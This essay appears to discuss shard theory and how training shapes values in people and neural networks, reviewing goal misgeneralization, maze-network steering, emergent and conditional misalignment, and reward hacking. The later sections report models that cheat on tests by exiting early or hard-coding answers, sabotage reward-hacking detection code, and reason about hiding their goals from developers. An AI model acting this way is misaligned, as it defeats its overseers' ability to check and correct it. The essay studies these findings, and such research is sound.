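People often go with whichever feeling is stronger at the time, but sometimes they notice that their judgements conflict. Richard Ngo gives an example in the discussion of his essay *Value systematization* (2023). Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from a group of people, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks to save the same group. They also think that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. Anyone who takes this conflict seriously has to revise a judgement or find a principle that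 explains the difference.

### Hiding the biscuits

According to shard theory, people can plan against their own habits because different shards are active at different times. On AXRP, Filan mentioned people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. Pope pointed out that someone who gave fixed weights to biscuits and fitness would have no reason to do this, because they could leave the packet on the desk and eat the right number. Keeping the packet out of reach makes sense if the desire for biscuits becomes strong only when they are in view. Someone planning the week with no biscuits around is influenced more by their concern for fitness, so they favour plans that keep the packet out of sight.

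In his nine theses (2022), Lawrence Chan argues that such planning could change a person permanently. If a person's health shard always keeps them away from the candy store, their taste for sweets is never strengthened by reward, while their habit of planning for health keeps getting stronger. In Chan's toy model, each shard has a score s, and its chance of determining what the person does is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the shards. If the only two shards are for health and sweets, and both score 0, each has a chance of 0.5. If rewards raise the health shard's score to 3 and the sweets shard stays at 0, the sweets shard's chance falls to 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.05.

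Chan agrees that a learner should become more consistent over time, but he isn't sure whether some shards push others out or they merge. He also found that the theory doesn't specify how much weight each shard has, or how their influences combine into one action.

Some shards respond to thoughts. Pope describes a shard that activates when a person is thinking rudely and makes the next thought less rude, without any visible reward. He believes people learn internal assessors, which reward or penalize thoughts directly. He compares them to a classifier that researchers trained on only 200 examples of positive and negative text and then used to push a language model towards positive writing. Such a classifier is useful for steering, but searching for the text it scores highest would probably turn up nonsense. Pope thinks people's assessors are similar, and that this is why people don't want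 brain surgery that would convince them everything is fine.

Pope and colleagues also suggest that large shards can behave as if they were negotiating, which might explain how moral reflection changes values. Suppose someone with ordinary rules against lying and stealing adopts utilitarianism to choose a charity. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, so it also has implications for lying. The person compares it with the old rules and, where they conflict, can adjust the new principle, apply it only to charity or give it up.

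Pope used to expect that shards would eventually make every such bargain that benefited them, leaving the person with one consistent ranking of outcomes. By 2023 he thought this would take far too much computation, because it requires predicting which situations will come up and which shards will be active in each. If he is right, people reconcile only a few of their values, depending partly on which conflicts they notice.

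### Why the interviewer doesn't eat meat

Pope used food as an example of a choice that involves little reflection. He said hardly anyone picks an apple by asking whether they want to be the sort of person who likes apples. Filan answered that he is a vegan, and that when he sees meat on a menu, he decides against it because of a principle rather than its taste.

Pope replied that Filan was "pretty unusual in this regard", and suggested that people tend to learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs. Someone who cares about human suffering and wants to apply the same principle everywhere may come to care about fish, although fish look nothing like people.

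Hundreds of millions of people follow religious food rules whatever they think of the taste, so calling Filan unusual explains little. The preference for symmetry is a better explanation, but then that preference, rather than the childhood rewards for kindness, explains most of the behavior. Most people who received such rewards still eat meat. Predicting who will stop would require knowing how much inconsistency bothers them and which differences between people and fish they consider relevant.

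There is some evidence that people learn this preference. Commenters on Ngo's essay cite Haidt's finding that educated Westerners are more likely than working-class people to justify moral judgements by whether anyone gets hurt. Schools and universities reward consistent argument, so a shard theorist can point to a real source of reinforcement. But an engineer who reproduced only a child's rewards for kindness would leave out these rewards for arguing well.

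### Two ways to be consistent

Symmetry also doesn't determine what a person will end up valuing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this point in 2022 about the plan in Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which was to train an AI to care about diamonds by ending each task near a diamond and giving reward there. Turner later added that he wasn't trying to build an AI that cares only about diamonds, which he considers extremely hard.

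Soares's reply, *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), raises several objections, including that the AI might come to value glittering things instead of diamonds. Another objection, about reflection, applies to any set of values. He argues that what shards become depends heavily on how the learner resolves conflicts between them.

He observes that most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this could decide to care more about people who are out of sight, or decide that people nearby deserve no more concern than the people under the bomb. Both conclusions are consistent, but they lead to opposite behaviour. Filan could likewise have removed the asymmetry between people and fish by caring less about people.

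The stronger feeling doesn't always prevail, either. Soares gives the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After reflection, that person may act on the unease instead. Shard theory doesn't specify how competing influences combine, so it can't predict when this will happen.

### Simplicity and conservatism

Ngo describes two pressures on people when they reflect. One favours simple values that cover many cases, and the other, which he calls conservatism, favours keeping the values they already have. He defines value systematization as learning to treat one's earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians are an extreme example. A milder one is someone who extends their concern for the people around them to a much wider group.

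Values can also become narrower. A person may start by caring about friendship in general and end up caring mainly about a few particular friends. Ngo thinks the drive to systematize is strongest in morality and weak elsewhere, such as in people's taste in food. On this view, Filan's diet changed because he came to see it as a moral matter.

Ngo finds shards a useful idea, but he thinks discussions of them overlook how much systematization can change a person. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it is useful. Similarly, an AI that had learned to form emotional bonds with people and to appear trustworthy might come to treat both as ways of gaining influence over them. This change could come late, just as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning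 an election.

One commenter asked why anyone would replace values they already hold, giving the example of a person who loves Alice and Bob and may work to improve the whole economy for their sake without starting to love everyone equally. Ngo answered that existing values often don't settle what to do when they conflict, or what counts as lying, and that a simpler value can fill those gaps. Another commenter suggested that people can fill the gaps with exceptions instead, much as a chess expert's rules become more detailed with experience. Ngo acknowledges that his account is very speculative.

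### Two learners with the same habits

Suppose Anna and Ben were both rewarded as children for helping people they could see, nearly all of them relatives and neighbours. Suppose also that they represent these situations in the same way, since the previous section showed that a difference in representation could be enough to make them diverge. Both would normally put a brother first, and both feel uneasy when they ignore a distant flood. Now each has to choose between the brother's car and the flood victims, and wants a principle for future cases like it.

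Ngo's two pressures can be turned into a rough score, in which lower is better:

cost = λ × (number of rules) + (strength of the feelings that the principle overrides).

Here λ measures how heavily the learner penalizes complicated principles. In this example, the wish to put family first has a strength of 3, and unease about distant suffering has a strength of 2. "Help whoever needs it most" is a single rule that overrides the wish, and "look after your own" is a single rule that overrides the unease. A compromise such as "family first, except in disasters, and then only up to a fixed sum" has three rules and overrides neither feeling.

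| Principle | Tolerates exceptions (λ = 0.5) | Dislikes exceptions (λ = 2) | Dislikes exceptions, and unease has a strength of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help whoever needs it most | 3.5 | 5 | **5** |
| Look after your own | 2.5 | **4** | 6 |
| Compromise with three rules | **1.5** | 6 | 6 |

Ben settles on loyalty if he is in the middle column, and Anna settles on impartial concern if she is in the last. They would still treat a child who fell over in front of them the same way, so a test using only such cases would show no difference. If both tolerated exceptions, they would keep the compromise, much like people who support their families and also give something to charity.

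Several things could make Anna's unease stronger than Ben's. A teacher may have praised her for asking how she would feel in a stranger's place, and so trained an assessor in her that penalizes thoughts of looking away. Ben's relatives may have shown more approval when he stood by the family. Innate differences probably matter too, as Bates's twin study suggests.

Where they think about the question could also matter. If shards depend on the situation, Ben's concern for his brother will be strongest at his brother's kitchen table, and Anna's concern for flood victims will be strongest just after she watches the news. A principle they adopt in one setting can then govern what they do in the other.

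They therefore differ in how much they dislike exceptions and in how strong each feeling is while they reflect. Neither difference would show up in a record of every reward they received for helping people.

### Reflection as a learned habit

Shard theorists can reply that people also learn how to reflect. One commenter on Soares's post calls reflection "a context like any other". On this view, a trainer can have a system reflect on its values and reward it when it reaches the intended conclusion. It remains uncertain how strongly a value learned in other tasks becomes active during reflection.

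This answers part of the objection. It means that training shapes reflection too, so reflection doesn't arrive afterward from outside and overturn what training achieved. Designers could study and influence it, as Anna's teacher did. But this leaves unexplained how Anna learned the assessors that determined which of her thoughts were rewarded, and what rewarded her while she was learning them. The explanation leads back to innate drives and other people's reactions, both of which can differ between learners who have the same habits of helping.

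Rewarding the right conclusion also has a practical weakness, because a system can learn to state the conclusion without being motivated by it. Another commenter, who proposed training a million AIs with different innate rewards and studying the results, worried that the AIs that seemed better might only be better at lying.

Turner's own reply resembles his argument about wireheading. An agent that mainly wants diamonds won't give up its concern for them, because it can see that doing so would lead to fewer diamonds. Where two values compete for resources without opposing each other, he expects a compromise. An agent that wants both diamonds and staples could use one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

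The argument is sound for a value that is active and dominant when the agent considers changing itself, but shard theory gives a reason to doubt that kindness will be. Kindness learned mostly face to face will be weak when someone reasons alone about distant people. Another commenter expects the final values to come mostly from the shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, and suggests these might be drives to do science or seek power.

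Pope is more optimistic. He thinks people are kinder when they consider how they want to behave than when they have to act, and that wanting to be good in future is fairly simple to learn. He also tested OpenAI's models on hypothetical cases. In one, an AI simulates a person after experimental brain surgery, and the simulated person is delighted with the result and recommends it. The older models gave this as a reason to operate on the real person, whereas GPT-4 described the sudden change in preferences as a warning. The tests were informal and covered only what the models wrote. Pope also accepts that the theory can't guarantee a good outcome, because some people are evil and a correct theory has to allow for that.

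### Changing one's mind in private

Pope doesn't want AI systems to share people's ability to rewrite their morality in private. At the time, he and his colleagues were developing a method to catch unexpected changes caused by further training. It would compare large numbers of conversations with a model before and after the training, and sort the differences into groups. If the training had made the model much fonder of geese, the comparison should reveal it, even if nobody had thought to test for that.

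Ruling out private changes of mind is a sensible precaution, but such changes may matter to the result. Anna could have reached her concern for strangers through private thinking. A model with fixed parameters can't turn such a conclusion into a lasting value. Ngo points out that later training could change this by building the model's thoughts about how to weigh its goals into its parameters. Developers could then inspect each training step and still miss what the model had learned from it.

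### Decent behaviour that depends on other people

The discussion so far assumes that people behave well because of their own values. *Alignment is social*, a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues instead that societies decide, through customs, courts and other institutions, which behaviour is acceptable, and then bring individual conduct into line. They do this without giving everyone the same innate preferences. Anna and Ben may never agree about strangers, but they can both pay the tax that funds foreign aid.

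Experiments support part of this explanation. Fehr and Gächter (2002) had students in groups of four decide how much money to put into a shared pot. Contributions rose over the rounds when members could pay to fine one another, and fell when they couldn't. But people also behave well when nobody is likely to check. Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. In 38 of those countries, staff were more likely to contact the owner if the wallet contained money, although they could probably have kept the money without consequences.

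Norms can also work through learning. Pope says that other people's feedback shapes which of our motives we endorse, so shard theory already includes norms among its causes. The two explanations differ about what happens when the feedback stops. If norms work mainly by forming values, a network could learn those values in training and keep them, but if norms work mainly by holding people to account every day, the network would need similar pressure for as long as it operates. The wallet evidence suggests that some of the effect lasts without supervision, though the shared-pot evidence suggests that some of it doesn't.

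Voudouris and colleagues list "plural and contested values" among the problems with using human judgement to train AI. If Anna and Ben disagreed about charity and both rated a model's advice on it, they would reward different answers, and the model might learn a mixture of values that neither holds.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even well-aligned individual systems wouldn't make a society safe, because alignment generally doesn't carry over from one level of organization to the next. A town full of people like Ben, all of them kind neighbours, could still be split by family feuds. The paper adds that AI systems may change the values people judge them by, which would make public disapproval a weaker check.

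The conference talk proposes building AI agents that recognise and follow a community's norms, and setting up citizen juries to oversee what models do. It also suggests using reinforcement learning to train models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in a debate. Under this last proposal, a model would have to defend a new principle to other people, which is nearly the opposite of private moral reflection. Its success would depend on the audience, since one that is easy to persuade would reward plausible excuses as readily as good reasons.

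## Experiments on how training shapes the goals of neural networks

Researchers can train the same neural network twice with different rewards and compare the results, which is impossible with a person. They choose everything the network learns from, so they can also test it in situations that its training left out. Shard theory predicts that a network's goals will depend on the situations in which it received reward, and that these goals will carry over to new situations roughly as a person's would.

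### Agents that ran past the coin

The first clear tests used small game-playing agents. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. The agents earned points only by touching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

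An agent can also hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to measure accidental hits, got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and the agents became much better at pursuing it. If an agent that always ran right had a 55.5% chance of hitting a randomly placed coin by accident, it would have missed the coin in only about 0.9% of all training levels (0.02 × 0.445). So a very small difference in reward had a large effect on what the agents learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

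This supports the prediction that goals depend on where the agents were rewarded. But the coin and the right-hand end of the level were both present at every reward, so the two-choice learner's update rule would have strengthened them equally. Yet the agents mostly learned to go to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever goal is easier to learn. Which goal is easier depends on the learner as well as on its rewards.

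The result is weaker evidence about whether networks generalize as people do, because nobody gave people the same test. Most people would probably go for the coin, but they have seen coins before. Someone who had only seen these levels might also run to the right.

Another experiment is easier to compare with human learning. Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They went to the gem 89% of the time. Young children, by contrast, usually extend a new object's name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) later trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze, and found that the agents detected the goal through one of the image's colour channels and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with different random numbers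 could change what an agent preferred. Copying a learner's architecture, rewards and learning rule exactly may therefore not reproduce its preferences in new situations.

The agents also played a game in which each chest needs a key. During training, they received reward only for opening chests, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This mistake looks quite human, since people who grew up poor sometimes keep saving long after they have enough.

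### A network drawn to cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023), Turner and five co-authors looked for something like shards inside one of these agents, a network that guides a mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a small area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

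The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. They predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps along the path. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed nearly two-fifths of the errors.

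The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner with two fixed goals might also go to whichever was closer, but it would measure distance in steps. The mouse's behavior resembles people's greater concern for a child they can see. The researchers found mostly the same pattern in over a dozen networks trained with the cheese in other places.

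About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of the grids, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these grids with activity recorded in other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

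They could also redirect the mouse without further training. Raising just one of 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

The maze study is the best evidence that reinforcement can produce several goals in one network, with the situation affecting which goal controls its behavior. It provides very little evidence about human-like generalization, because a network that seeks both cheese and a corner of the maze has nothing resembling a moral view.

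### Insecure code and dinner guests

The maze network began with random connections, whereas a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human text when its developers start to shape its behavior. A small amount of further training can then have surprisingly wide effects.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user who seems new to programming asks for code, and the assistant provides code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model about topics other than code. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. When they told it they were bored, it sometimes suggested taking a lot of sleeping pills.

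Filan (2025) discussed the experiment on AXRP with Owain Evans, the paper's last author. The model gave harmful or malicious ("misaligned") answers to about 20% of a set of questions chosen because they brought out the effect. On a broader set fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers in thousands of attempts. Evans recalled a much higher rate, perhaps 60%, for the newer GPT-4.1.

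Evans said that his team found the effect by accident. They were testing whether models can describe their own behaviour, and asked some to rate their alignment from 0 to 100. The models that wrote insecure code gave themselves low scores. Betley wondered whether they really were misaligned more broadly, and began asking them open-ended questions.

Two comparisons helped identify the cause. A model trained on nearly the same requests, but with secure code in reply, gave misaligned answers at most 1% or 2% of the time. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in a summary of the research, notes that insecure code didn't cause misalignment either when the examples presented it as educational. That code had the same flaws, but the assistant wasn't deceiving anyone. What the model learned seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

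Training on code also changed the model's answers about dinner guests, which on its face counts against shard theory. If values are tied to the situations in which a learner acquired them, training on code should mostly affect programming. The experiment isn't a direct test, though, because the model learned by imitating examples and received no rewards.

### Cues from the training data

The spread of misalignment depends heavily on what else is in the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes in which fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When a user asked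 how to make money quickly "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned.

The researchers also mixed the insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions either plainly or with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which is text formatted as computer code.

| How researchers asked the questions | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
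|---|---|---|
| Plainly, after any mixture with up to 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| As a Python string, after 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| As a Python string, after 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only plain questions would have concluded that these models were safe. Later training on good examples did not reliably remove the problem. Models trained on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

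A calculation with made-up numbers shows how one learning rule can produce both the broad spread and the dependence on cues. Suppose a model's score for a bad answer starts at −4 everywhere, which gives a probability of σ(−4) ≈ 0.02. Two features can raise the score, one present in every conversation and the other only when the text looks like code.

Training on bad code alone always presents both features, so they share the change equally. If the score for code rises by 6, from −4 to 2, each feature contributes 3, and the score in ordinary conversation rises to −1. If the training data also contain good answers in ordinary conversation, the score there stays close to −4, so the code feature has to contribute all 6.

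| Training data | Probability of a bad answer in code-like text | Probability of a bad answer in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bad code only | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Bad code and good conversations | 0.88 | 0.02 |

A learner confines a lesson to one kind of situation only if it has experience of behaving differently elsewhere, so a lesson that spreads broadly is compatible with values depending on learning history. The calculation doesn't explain why training on insecure code made the model broadly malicious, when it could equally have become careless or started answering everything in Python.

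### Cheating with and without permission

Reward can have similar effects. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) is about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended, such as by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers first told a pretrained model about such tricks, through either extra documents or its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because the tricks would work on them.

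At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to do worse on tests of quite different behavior. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about hiding its goals from its developers. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Later training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working alone on longer tasks.

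MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the model before each task that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, even though the same conduct earned the same reward as before. Anthropic compared the technique to the party game Mafia, in which players lie to their friends without becoming dishonest outside the game.

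This fits Turner's claim that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. Rewarding a model for cheating may strengthen a thought like "I deceive the people I work for" if its instructions forbade the cheating, but "I do what the instructions allow" if they permitted it. An engineer who copied a child's rewards, but not the child's understanding of what each reward was for, might therefore produce values quite different from the child's.

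Dubiński and colleagues offer a less favorable explanation for part of the effect. When they used the same method to train models on bad examples, misaligned answers disappeared from ordinary tests. But the answers returned when a test prompt included the permission or just resembled it in form. Even some prompts that meant the opposite of the permission brought them back. So the models had partly learned to misbehave after a certain kind of sentence, whatever it meant. The problem was smaller when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably has both features, so the result may apply less strongly there.

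### How solid the effect is

By 2026 other groups had produced emergent misalignment with several training methods and many kinds of data, including bad medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that the single rate usually used to measure misalignment depends on which model judges the answers, where researchers set the threshold and which questions they ask. This rate can also count a loss of ability as a change in conduct. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways, so "broadly misaligned" may describe several different changes.

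*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small features of the training data can determine the result. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. The paper found only limited evidence of any stable internal sign of the change.

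One online commenter argues more narrowly that the experiments with high rates of misalignment mostly train and test models on requests for advice, while the spread from code to other subjects is fairly weak. If he is right, misalignment doesn't spread easily between subjects, which is closer to what shard theory would predict. The 6% figure for GPT-4o supports him, but the much higher rate Evans recalled for GPT-4.1 doesn't.

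### Why narrow lessons spread

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that had become generally malicious with one that gave bad advice on a single subject, such as medicine. A model can learn the narrow version only if training also penalizes changes to its answers on other subjects. The general version fits the bad examples better for the same amount of change to the model. It also survives random disturbance better, which makes it the flatter solution in the sense used in the earlier section on architecture.

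The model probably learns the general version so easily because of its pretraining text. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal pattern that controls much of the effect and is most active on text by morally dubious characters. This fits the theory that post-training selects a character from those in the pretraining text. Weak forms of shard theory are compatible with this if training strengthened the thoughts typical of such a character. But shard theory hadn't led anyone to expect the effect, and a preregistered survey found that experts hadn't expected it either.

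Two other explanations don't rely on characters. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that the narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. That may be part of the explanation, but Betley and colleagues also saw the effect in a model with no safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates whether the spread is surprising given the original model's representations. If the model already represents insecure code and malicious advice as similar, training on one should naturally affect the other. The two-choice learner generalizes in the same way, according to how many features two situations share. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also criticizes most other explanations for relying on complicated and subjective ways of manipulating a model's internal activity.

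All of these explanations except the erosion of safety training attribute how broadly a network generalizes a lesson to its pretraining. This counts against the idea that a network will generalize as people do because its rewards resemble theirs.

### When a model's opinions form

If a language model's values came from reward, they should change most during the training stage that uses reward or human preferences. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Drifts*, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At many points during post-training, they asked each model 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 subjects. Another model classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

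The opinions appeared early, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. The smallest Llama model trained on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and 72.3% of its answers about immigration were neutral. Training on it raised the Llama model's share of neutral answers on the topic by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training. Alpaca is a set of artificial instructions, and 67% of its answers about immigration were supportive. Training on it left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. The makers of both datasets set out to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold any view about immigration.

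In the next stage, the models trained on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model had preferred. Bhatia and colleagues report that this had little effect on opinions, because the two answers usually differed in style and rarely in the values they expressed. But some effects were larger. Support on climate change rose by 20 points with one training method and by 27 with another.

The researchers then wrote 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a view and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, direct preference optimization raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. Reinforcement learning, an older method that penalizes a model for moving away from its earlier answers, changed it by 0 points. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes, which is consistent with the formula with β in the section on prediction.

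These results fit Byrnes's view that the later stages of training only adjust what a model has already learned by imitation. The same pairs of answers also produced different opinions under different methods, which shows that the learning rule can matter as much as the preferences it learns from. But expressing an opinion about immigration in a short answer is far from having a value in shard theory's sense, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't test whether the models would act on these opinions.

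### Small wrongs in people

Emergent misalignment has no exact human counterpart, because nobody has trained people on 6,000 minor acts of sabotage, but several older experiments are useful for comparison.

Hartshorne and May (1928) gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in class, in sports and at home. Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another, and the correlations between tests were typically about 0.2. These low correlations support shard theory's account of people, although combining many tests reveals more consistency. They also make the models trained on a mixture of code and conversation look more human than the ones trained on insecure code alone.

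Dishonesty can grow with practice. Garrett and colleagues (2016) had adults advise a partner on how much money was in a jar, and made it profitable to exaggerate. The exaggerations grew over the session, while the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, weakened. But participants only repeated the same kind of lie in the same task, and the experiment gave them little chance to turn to other kinds of wrongdoing.

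There is better evidence that small good deeds can change how people see themselves. In an experiment by Freedman and Fraser (1966), 17% of Californian householders agreed to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving on their lawn. Among those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject, 76% agreed. Among those who had instead signed an unrelated petition to keep California beautiful, nearly half agreed. One explanation is that people who do a small favour begin to think of themselves as public-spirited. Later studies have mostly found weaker effects.

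How other people describe an act matters too. Petrosino and colleagues (2010) reviewed 29 controlled experiments and found that taking young offenders to court didn't reduce later crime compared to handling them informally, and seemed to increase it slightly. Being officially labeled an offender may have changed how they saw themselves, but a court case also disrupts schooling and brings young people into contact with other offenders.

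The closest human parallel to inoculation prompting is an experiment on children's drawing. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing pictures, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave a third group nothing. A week or two later, the children who had expected the certificate spent 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 18% for those who received it as a surprise and 17% for those who got nothing. As with Anthropic's model, the effect of the same reward depended on what the learner took it to mean.

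People and models therefore both learn from the apparent meaning of what they do, but they seem to differ in how broadly they generalize from one lesson. People rarely go from sloppy or dishonest work to admiring mass murderers, perhaps because they have years of decent behaviour in other settings. The harmless recipes and helpful conversations in Dubiński's mixtures play a similar role, but the resulting models could still change character when a prompt mentioned fishing or asked for a Python string.

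### Turner's later verdict

Turner considers the maze results strong evidence that trained networks contain a blend of goals that different situations activate. He has written that he stopped developing the theory partly because he was burned out and partly because he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems have several such goals. He looked for shards in the maze network and thinks he found them. He also thinks researchers can learn to predict an agent's goals from its history of rewards. The colour experiments suggest that such predictions have limits, because some preferences depended on random numbers.

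Turner has also defended his claim that trained systems do not aim at reward. Language models often cheat on programming tests, for example by writing the expected answers directly into their code. He regards this as exploiting a badly specified task rather than pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

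The distinction can be hard to apply. One commenter described a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead changed the timer to always show zero. Whether the timer was part of the task or part of the reward depends on how those terms are defined. Another commenter thought that recent models seem to want to "solve the task" in some contexts, and that this goal is closer to reward than to what their users intend.

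Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. Models are trained on stories in which clever AI systems pursue reward, and they may learn to do the same. He has also concluded that developers can give a model the priorities they choose more easily than he expected, and a developer could choose reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer that tampers with its reward signal. To count as one, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

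A more sceptical commenter expects shard theory to fail for systems that are better than current language models at reflecting on their goals. The experiments can't settle this, because the maze network couldn't reflect at all and the language models mostly gave short answers, with no chance to reconsider what they had learned.
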